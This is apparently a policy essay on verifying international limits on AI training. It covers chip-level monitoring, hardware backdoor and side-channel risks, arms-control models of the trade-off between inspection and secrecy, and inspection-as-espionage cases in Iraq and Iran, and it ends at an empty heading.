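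Much of this work concerns inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in checking inference first, so that states could pause training and still use their approved models. Checking that a training run obeys agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui thinks researchers should keep working on inference but warns against putting most of their technical and political effort into it. A state that thinks it is behind in AI might find a pause much harder to accept than limits on training.

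### What a chip might hide

All of these designs contain chips, and it is extremely difficult to prove that a chip has no hidden functions. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a few of them could leak a private key, falsify a count or shut the chip down when it receives a secret signal.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises this problem for the facility where inspectors re-run samples. Most organisations don't have to worry about hardware backdoors, but here the likely attackers are among the world's most capable states. They might have tampered with the hardware at any of several companies, from the chip's designer to the makers of its memory. The paper says it is unclear what would give both sides enough confidence in the hardware.

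Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of methods for checking how chips are designed and made, which concluded that no single method was enough against a highly capable opponent. An attacker could hide a function in a component the designer bought from another company, swap the silicon inside a finished package, or change the silicon's chemical make-up without altering the visible circuit. Software updates cannot fix these problems after installation.

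One reply is to take some of the chips apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors could choose chips at random, strip them layer by layer and scan the circuits. This destroys the chips, but the results are evidence about the ones that remain. By the same sampling arithmetic as before, if someone has altered 1% of 20,000 chips, destroying 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If someone has altered only 20 chips, the chance is about 26%.

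Sampling works better when the manufacturer has put the same hidden function in every chip, because any sample will contain it. Inspectors must still recognise the function, which is much easier in a small, simple chip than in an AI chip. This is a good reason to give the security tasks to simple processors with published designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that open-source processors exist but are far slower than leading AI chips. Their speed matters less if they only compute hashes or compare results.

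Another answer is to put sensors outside the chip. A hidden function might falsify a chip's report, but it would have trouble disguising the current that a large training run draws. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says outside measurements are likely to resist some kinds of manipulation better than reports from hardware in an opponent's data centre. Like coarse location checks, these measurements also give the host some protection because they lack detail. But a digital sensor contains a chip too, so the host would want to inspect it and control where its readings went.

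The inspector can also combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers. One consists of security features in the AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. The benefit would be much smaller if the failures had a common cause, such as a corrupt team of inspectors that installed all the devices.

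Extra layers also help the inspector more than the host. Each added device makes cheating harder, but it is another piece of foreign equipment that might leak the host's secrets. The optical splitter is valuable because it protects the host by letting them see what the inspector receives.

*A system overview* argues more broadly that the equipment doesn't have to be perfect. A state that cheats on an agreement usually wants to keep its cheating secret, so it has to defeat every layer every time, while the inspector has to catch it only once. But the state can improve its odds by practising on copies of the equipment, and it might explain away a failed check as a malfunction. The draft therefore recommends that the parties study common faults in advance and agree on a procedure for investigating them, with the host disclosing more at each stage.

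I find this reply fairly convincing for large training runs, which take months and leave many chances for discovery.

### How long it might take

Governments could not rely on most of these methods today. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that many are not yet ready to deploy at scale, though they are increasingly feasible. The closest available product to a guarantee processor is confidential computing, a set of features in some chips that isolates data and can attest to which software is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that using it to regulate AI chips still needs research and development. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that users have to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys, that protection against skilled physical attacks is limited, and that current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models.

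| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Estimate of time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | A design; confidential computing provides some of its functions | Petrie and colleagues: key components possible "in the coming years", with early versions less secure |
| Traffic gateway | A detailed design; a related pilot on one rack | Cankaya and colleagues: a small team for a few months to build a demonstration |
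| Re-running samples | Prototypes and a pilot; no facility that rival states both trust | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*: possibly years of collaboration on the facility |
| Current sensor | Tested on one chip | None given |
| Cryptographic proof | A working system for inference; proofs about training less advanced | *AViD Workshop 2026*: real-time proofs for leading models plausible in coming years |

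The estimates in the table cover very different amounts of work. A gateway that works in a laboratory might take a few months to build, but two governments would then have to test it, make many copies, inspect the copies and install them. *A system overview* says installation should take weeks or months and cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet met these goals in a full-scale data centre. The Oxford report says a few years could be enough for a broader verification system if governments made a serious effort.

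A cruder agreement could start sooner. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres turn back on. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt. It is fairly easy to verify that a data centre is idle, but both countries would lose the everyday services it provides.

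## Whether checking compliance must expose secrets

The three views disagree most basically about how much a check has to reveal. Sceptics expect a rival's inspectors to learn things the rival government can use. People who would build on export-control tools think hosts could tolerate this, and people who favour joint equipment think engineers can prevent most of it. Political scientists have studied the same problem in agreements on warships, missiles and nuclear material.

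### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could avoid one by agreeing to stop and letting each other's inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely do so because inspectors who may see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their side win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off, the term that the UN Scientific Advisory Board now applies to AI.

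In their model, a host can secretly try to build a new weapon, and an inspector can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. In each round, an attempt costs the host k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and the inspector can use the saving to reward the host for staying unarmed. The host will keep its promise if:

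δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total saving, which is the most the inspector can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the host would be with the weapon than under punishment. δ (below 1) discounts the next round relative to the present. The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating, since the inspector withdraws it if the weapon appears or monitoring exposes the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

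If δ is 0.9, λ is 10%, S is 1, G is 6 and k is 0.1, the right side is 0.44, and the left side reaches it when τ is about 43%. Monitoring has to be fairly good, but it can be far from perfect. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, applies the same reasoning to an AI agreement, which would only have to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance became the rational choice.

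The second condition limits how much monitoring the host can safely accept:

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)P] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what the inspector could get from a conflict, given what monitoring has revealed. N is the host's payoff once it has the weapon, and P is its payoff without a deal if its attempt to get the weapon fails. Each round of peace is worth 1 to the two sides together, so lasting peace is worth 1/(1 − δ). The left side adds up what each side could get by leaving the deal after the current round, the inspector by attacking with its new information and the host by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the total exceeds the value of lasting peace, no division of the benefits will keep both sides in the deal.

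In the example, lasting peace is worth 10. If N is 9 and P is 3, the condition holds only while W(τ) is below about 6.5. Suppose that without inspections, the inspector could get 6 from a conflict. If the monitoring needed to deter cheating raises this to 6.2, a deal is possible. If the monitoring raises it to 7, no deal will last, even though both sides would have been better off with one.

Without the second condition, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave the inspector no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save money. So distrust between Washington and Beijing doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. The harder problem is that neither can convincingly promise not to use what its inspectors learn.

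A state can avoid the problem if it can learn enough from satellites and spies, because the host then doesn't have to give it access. This might work for finding large data centres. But *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that such methods alone can't reliably verify compliance with rules on AI development, so an agreement on training would probably need the host's cooperation.

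*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies a similar game to AI. Two countries would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. One proposes a level of monitoring, and the other accepts or refuses. The paper points out that a cheat loses less if caught late, so deterrence then needs more monitoring. This could matter a great deal for AI, since a country would still have a forbidden model after inspectors discovered the training run.

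### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' largest warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was confident it would hear about any serious violation.

Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because factories could switch from civilian to military production, so states would have needed inspections. Britain refused them partly because inspectors could have revealed to its rivals and to France, its ally, that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

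The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see from space. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him.

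The best evidence is government records showing that officials discussed the trade-off at the time. For example, the CIA warned in a 1951 report that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases make up almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not that the trade-off caused that spending.

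### Telling uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is worse for some technologies than others. One reason is that inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. How hard this is depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it between uses.

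The other reason is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors checking a widely used technology are more likely to see something else of value. Vaynman and Volpe studied 29 cases involving 24 military technologies:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. States relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
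| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, such as nuclear technology. States sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". |

Anti-satellite weapons show how arms control can fail when checking compliance would expose secrets. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Moscow wanted a ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, Washington worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites, and three rounds of talks failed. Inspections might have settled these concerns, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information they disclosed could create an unacceptable risk.

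Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and both kinds of user will want AI for almost everything. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, calls it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their data, though they expected most of the excluded technologies to be widely used and hard to distinguish as military or civilian. AI chips fit that description, since a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same model of chip. But an inspector checking a limit on training size only has to distinguish a very large training run from everything else, and such a run needs thousands of connected chips and a lot of power.

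*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the most advanced computing somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and count, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer or biological weapons. It is still uncertain how easily inspectors can recognise training in practice. Kimpson's current sensor worked well on one chip, while *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests power monitoring for whole data centres on simulated readings.

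The bigger problem is that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the military, as Daley notes. But governments can influence how closely these uses are combined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less by accident.

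Vaynman and Volpe explain the missile agreements of the 1970s differently from Coe and Vaynman. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Later, the Soviets moved the missiles into hardened silos but kept the space rockets on open pads, which made them easy to tell apart even without better satellites. Both explanations could be right, but this one suggests that where states put their equipment can make verification easier.

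So AI chips in general belong in the dead zone, but the largest training clusters could be closer to nuclear plants if governments kept military work out of them. The comparison is still imperfect, because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's economy, while a large training cluster may contain one of the country's most valuable commercial secrets.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. This could help with rules on military AI but would do less for a limit on training, which a civilian company could also break.

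### What compute checks could expose

The damage from a check depends on what the inspector learns and who else gets the information:

| Secret | How a check might expose it | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre sites | Location checks, chip registries, visits | Military planners choosing targets; hackers |
| Customers | Rental records, company reports | Export-control officials; competing cloud companies |
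| Utilisation, or how busy the chips are | Power meters, telemetry, licence renewals | Intelligence analysts; rival AI developers |
| Training methods | Interviews, code reviews, network monitoring, re-running work | Rival AI developers and their governments |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a model | Re-running work, compromised monitors, very detailed physical measurements | Anyone who wants the model without paying to train it |

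The location of a large commercial data centre is often hard to keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions satellite images, news reports, social media and suppliers' public statements as ways to find one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, five of which need little or no access from the host. If a rival already knows where a site is, the host reveals almost nothing by confirming it.

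*Verification for International AI Governance* warns that armed forces that depend on AI chips won't want a rival to know where all of them are, even in peacetime, because hackers could also use the information. Businesses might not mind, so an agreement could require precise locations from companies but account for military chips in another way.

Customer records lead most directly to denial, because American officials could use an inspector's list of customers to decide which data centres to investigate under the Commerce Department's remote-access rule.

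Utilisation is less obviously sensitive, but Daley warns that an analyst could combine records of chip use and outages with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate how quickly a country could redirect its chips in a crisis. Like Britain with its empty stores, the host might be hiding a weakness, such as a data centre full of chips it can't keep running.

A company might spend a year developing a better training method that a competitor could copy from a page of notes. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting AI developers through interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. These inspections would help find hidden projects, but they would be hard to conduct without exposing some training methods.

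A rival that obtained the weights could skip the training. Copying them usually requires access to the computers that store them, but physical measurements can also reveal them. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) describes attacks in which someone measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs a model. The attacker guesses one of the weights, predicts how the power would vary if the guess were right, and keeps the guess that best matches the measurements. Similar measurements can reveal a model's structure or the data a user has given it. A meter on a building's main supply would probably reveal far less, because it measures the combined power use of thousands of chips.

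The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a well-resourced attacker might compromise some hardware-based monitors and use them to leak sensitive information. The attacker might not be the inspector, so a host has to trust the inspector's security as well as its intentions.

Better technology won't necessarily make hosts more willing to accept inspections. Daley argues that AI helps inspectors both detect cheating and extract secrets from the same readings. A host may respond by sharing less, which leaves the inspector less certain and more inclined to demand access. The host also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from stored readings. That is a good reason to delete them soon after each check, although the host would need a way to confirm the deletion.

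### Adding the cost of denial

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspector exploits what it has learned by starting a conflict, which ends the deal. A government with export controls might instead be able to keep inspecting data centres under an agreement while using what it learned to block the host's supply of chips.

The following illustration adds this risk. It is not part of Coe and Vaynman's model, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an agreement is worth V to the host, side information costs it L, and the check adds a probability q that the inspector's government will cut it off from chips, at a cost of D. The host should accept if:

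V − L − qD ≥ 0, or q ≤ (V − L)/D

If V is 10, L is 6 and D is 20, the host should accept as long as q is no more than 4/20, or 20%. Above that, it should refuse, even if it has no intention of cheating. Negotiators could respond by reducing the side information or the chance of denial:

| Change | Highest original chance of denial at which the host accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Halve the cost of side information | 35% |
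| Halve the chance of denial | 40% |
| Remove all side information | 50% |
| Remove any chance of denial | Any |

With these numbers, reducing the chance of denial helps slightly more than reducing the harm from side information. If the host initially puts the chance of denial at 38%, halving that chance persuades it to accept the agreement, but halving the harm from side information does not. The difference is larger if negotiators can remove one problem completely. A host that is sure it won't lose its chips accepts despite the leaks, but eliminating the leaks isn't enough if the host thinks denial is more likely than not.

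If the host's loss from side information, L, is more than two-thirds of the agreement's value, halving L helps more than halving the chance of denial. For example, if L is 8, halving it raises the acceptable chance of denial from 10% to 30%, while halving the chance of denial raises the limit only to 20%. Negotiators should therefore worry more about leaks where inspectors would come close to model weights or military sites, and more about denial where they would only count chips.

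Reducing side information can also make denial less likely, because officials can't trace a reseller from serial numbers they don't receive. If better equipment cuts L from 6 to 3 and q from 40% to 25%, the host's net result improves from a loss of 4 to a gain of 2.

The host's estimate of q will depend partly on what people in the inspector's country say they want. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for instance, proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, by reliably tracking where they are and using export controls and firmware features to keep them from rogue actors. This might be a sensible way to stop terrorists, but a Chinese official would want to know who decides which actors count as rogue.

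The harm from denial, D, may also change. If China could replace most American chips with its own, D might fall from 20 to 5, and China could accept a chance of denial as high as 80%. Building its own chip industry could therefore make China more willing to accept checks, although it would also give Washington less control over the equipment in Chinese data centres.

### Objections to the model

States have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections, which may seem to contradict Coe and Vaynman's argument. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe report that the officials also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb. In 1990, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries accepted inspections of their tanks and aircraft,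 with limits on when and where inspectors could go.

These agreements are consistent with the model if the secrets at risk were worth less than the benefits. But the reasoning is circular if the theory judges how severe the trade-off was only by whether states signed. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by examining what officials believed during the negotiations, though the INF case shows that those beliefs can change. Soviet leaders came to think that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. If Chinese or American leaders concluded something similar about their own agencies, the trade-off could become milder without any new technology.

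Others object that the model skips the question of whether rivals are willing to negotiate at all. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that researchers should take up that question before asking how to enforce an agreement. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting advantage from winning the AI race may not want even a perfectly verified agreement. This objection can't be answered within the model, which is built on the assumption that both sides would gain from avoiding the race.

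Politics also influences how much monitoring is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are such an obstacle only because the monitoring that would satisfy them would reveal too much. That seems too strong, since opponents who dislike any agreement can keep asking for more inspections.

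One of the model's less troubling simplifications is that only one side can arm. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold if both can. The model's treatment of false alarms matters more for compute. In the model, monitoring may miss a violation but never wrongly flags a host that complied. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would make little difference but that many would make a deal harder to sustain, because a host might be punished even if it complied. Sensors like Kimpson's could produce many false alarms at the scale of a data centre.

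Several AI researchers accept that there is a trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets, but think it is manageable. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects workable compromises for most of the agreements it examines, because a check that reveals only whether a party is complying avoids the trade-off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) imagines isolated data centres that release only minimal statements of compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that, with present technology, inspectors could limit their visits to the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

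This optimism conflicts less with Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism than it appears to, because they are mainly concerned with military uses of AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* also says that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would be very hard to verify, but it is more optimistic about verifying rules on training in data centres.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, but argues that states could control the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, even if the trade-off were less than ideal. In the illustration above, if fear of such a system raised the agreement's value to the host from 10 to 20, the host could accept up to a 70% chance of denial without any improvement in the equipment.

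## When inspection was used for espionage, or accused of it

Coe and Vaynman's model depends on the risk that an inspector's government will use what it learns against the host country. In the 1990s, the United States used a United Nations disarmament mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iran says that UN nuclear inspectors have also helped its enemies, but it has published little evidence for this. The Soviet Union repeatedly called inspection a cover for spying between 1946 and 1963, before any inspectors had arrived.

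### The UN Special Commission in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear inspectorate, was responsible for the nuclear programme, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the rest. In return, according to Responsible Statecraft (2023), the embargo on Iraqi oil was to end once UNSCOM certified that the weapons no longer posed a threat.

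Iraq had just lost a war, so inspectors had unusually broad access and could go almost anywhere without notice. The Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* describes about 150 cameras that sent live pictures of industrial equipment to Baghdad, along with sensors, field laboratories, five helicopters and flights by American U-2 spy planes.

UNSCOM had few experts of its own, so governments lent it theirs, usually kept paying them and took them back afterwards. It also had no satellites or informants. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) observed that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photo. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, where inspection teams received secret briefings. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who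 led UNSCOM until 1997, had command of the U-2 surveillance plane, but Responsible Statecraft notes that it flew from an American base in Saudi Arabia.

Iraq gave UNSCOM good reasons to want this help. Iraqi officials moved equipment ahead of inspections and denied until 1995 that Iraq had made biological weapons. In 1991 they kept inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them leaving with documents about the nuclear programme. According to Time, the inspectors went from monitoring to spying because Saddam Hussein had no intention of cooperating.

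By the mid-1990s UNSCOM suspected that Saddam's security services were hiding the weapons, so it wanted to listen to their radios. This had a real disarmament purpose, but the same services guarded Saddam, so a recording that helped inspectors trace a truckload of documents might also help Washington locate him.

### What the United States collected

On 6 January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work on Iraqi concealment to learn about Saddam's security services. Their sources were in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, according to the Arms Control Association.

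Two days later the Post reported, citing American and UN officials, that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. Klevnas, who sent the article to a mailing list for campaigners against the Iraq sanctions, highlighted the claim that much of this interception had been within UNSCOM's mandate. At first, inspectors used commercial radio scanners. In 1998 the United States replaced these with automated equipment and sent the recordings to its own analysts, so UNSCOM could no longer control who heard them.

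In March the Post reported a separate operation. UNSCOM had installed equipment in 1996 to transmit pictures from its cameras to Baghdad. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Post's sources said that the American technicians who installed and operated this equipment had hidden antennas in it that picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that, according to the Post, UNSCOM did not know about the operation, authorise it or benefit from it.

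The evidence for the first operation is strong, because the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic. The claim about hidden antennas relies on unnamed officials and classified documents cited by the Post. White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but would not discuss whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM. He said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

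Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' work and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus, denying that UNSCOM had facilitated spying. Butler may have been sincere if the Americans had hidden the second operation from UNSCOM. Intelligence gained as a byproduct can still be very valuable, and whether Washington had collected it on purpose made little difference to Iraq.

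Ekéus was more critical after leaving UNSCOM. The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* reports that he accused the United States and other powers of using the inspections for their own ends, including tracking Saddam's movements. He also said they had at times created crises that could have justified military action. Musings on Iraq (2018), a history blog, summarises his claim that the Americans began placing eavesdropping devices in UNSCOM's communications system as early as spring 1992. Ekéus had often condemned Iraq's treatment of the inspectors, so he had no obvious reason to take its side.

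Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led many of the inspections, resigned in August 1998 because he thought Washington and the Security Council were not supporting them firmly enough. He later said that American intelligence had taken over the eavesdropping and stopped sharing most of the results with UNSCOM. He also alleged that the CIA had tried to use a June 1996 inspection to help a coup. Ritter knew the work firsthand, but he had fallen out with the officials he accused, and the coup allegation remains much less certain than the eavesdropping.

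### The bombing of December 1998

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM at the end of October 1998, partly resumed cooperating in November under threat of attack, and then obstructed further inspections. Butler reported the obstruction in December and withdrew the inspectors for their safety. American and British bombing began on 16 December. Some newspapers later wrote that Iraq had expelled the inspectors, and FAIR, a US media watchdog, has repeatedly corrected them.

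The aircraft and missiles hit weapons-related sites, as well as the headquarters and barracks of the security services the United States had been eavesdropping on. The reports of 6 January claimed that information from UNSCOM's work had helped Washington choose the targets. This is quite plausible, since the intercepts concerned the same organisations. But the United States also had satellites, spy planes and defectors, and it has published nothing that shows which source led to which target. The claim that the inspections helped it choose targets therefore has less support than the claim that they helped it eavesdrop.

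UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The newspaper reports made its return almost impossible, but they did not cause the breakdown, because the bombing had ended inspections before they appeared. At the end of 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a reformed commission, which could not begin inspections until November 2002.

U.S. policy on sanctions had also weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate. In 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Iraqi leaders could reasonably doubt that they would get the sanctions relief offered in Resolution 687, even if no inspector had spied on them.

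Despite its problems, UNSCOM was very effective at disarmament. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and, in 1996, of Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Ekéus told UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, that by 1998 "we were certain that Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities had been eliminated". UNSCOM and the IAEA still considered their work unfinished, because Iraq had not fully explained its biological and chemical weapons programmes. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* recounts that the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no weapons of mass destruction after the 2003 invasion.

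The United States lost a great deal too, because a few years of radio intercepts were worth less than inspectors who could have kept checking. Ekéus points out that once the inspectors had gone, governments had to rely on their own meagre intelligence, which contained a lot of guesswork about Saddam's intentions. They then used this intelligence to justify a war.

### Iran and the atomic agency

The IAEA inspected Iran's declared enrichment programme for more than two decades. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, describes the access in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025). Inspectors made hundreds of visits a year, totalling more than 1,000 person-days. Before the attacks of June 2025, they had verified more than 20,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at three plants.

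*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises the agency's findings about Iran's undeclared nuclear work at four sites, some of which Iran had cleaned up before inspectors arrived. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which consists of member governments, found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, all three sites that the United States bombed were declared and under inspection.

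Iran had accused the agency before. In August 2012, explosives cut the power lines to Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, and the next morning inspectors asked to make an unannounced visit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site* reported that Iran's atomic chief asked whether the two events were connected. The timing was suspicious, but unannounced visits are also an ordinary part of an inspector's job.

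Days before the 2025 attacks, Iran claimed to have obtained secret Israeli documents. The Iranian news agency Fars quoted unnamed sources who said that the IAEA had passed confidential Iranian communications to Israel. According to the Russian news agency TASS, Fars also alleged that the IAEA had disclosed the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

The documents Iran published don't support its claim that the IAEA colluded with Israel. According to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, they were mostly correspondence about an academic panel in 2020, involving Israel's former envoy to the IAEA. They did not appear to deal directly with Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general. Ynet is an Israeli outlet and may not be neutral, but Iran had good reason to publish its strongest evidence.

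In September 2025 Iran released more material, including personal photographs of Grossi. Its intelligence minister alleged that Israel had been spying on the IAEA, according to Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. This accusation makes the agency a victim rather than a collaborator, and it is easier to believe because intelligence services have obvious reasons to target an inspectorate. But Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* noted that nobody could independently verify Iran's claims.

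Mohammad Eslami, Iran's current atomic chief, has pointed to the precision of the strikes, saying that one hit the exact room in a fuel plant that the IAEA had helped to equip. He asked how anyone could have done this without the agency's information.

A precise strike is weak evidence of a leak if the attacker has other ways of finding its targets. To take invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that inspection data reached Israel, and thinks a strike this precise would be 90% likely with that data and 60% likely without it. After the strike, the observer should raise the chance of a leak only to about 14% (0.09/(0.09 + 0.54)). Israel did have other sources. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul* describes how Israeli operatives inside Iran helped to target air defences, missile launchers and commanders during the war.

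The Jerusalem Post reports that Grossi calls the accusations "lies" and says the bombed sites were already well known. When Iranian officials said the agency's report had helped make the attack possible, he told Al Jazeera that treating the report as a "green light" was "absolutely absurd", according to The National (2025).

In the clearest case of espionage, the agency found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained its highly confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Albright and colleagues note that the agency did not explain how Iran got them. JNS quotes Grossi as saying that Iran obtained them a few years earlier. A host that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and move its equipment, so inspectors, too, need to protect their secrets.

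### Information that Israel did not have to steal

Iran's adversaries get some of the IAEA's information without any leak, because the agency sends its reports on Iran to member states, which include Israel and the United States. The reports are supposed to be confidential, but the Associated Press saw the November 2026 report on the day the agency circulated it. A count of centrifuges at a named plant might be as useful to an air force as to an arms-control analyst.

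In *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that the attacks could convince other states that transparency helps adversaries find targets or justify strikes. She is unconvinced by Iran's claim that the IAEA's technical conclusions were political, since they repeated concerns from many earlier reports. But she thinks it was reasonable for Iran's president to ask what guarantee there was against another attack if Iran cooperated.

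Intelligence agencies also supply information to inspectors. In 2018 Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and the IAEA has used its contents. The agency would be foolish to ignore good evidence because of its source. But when inspectors ask questions that came from Israeli intelligence, Iranian officials can more easily suspect that the answers will go back to it.

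### Access to Iran after the attacks

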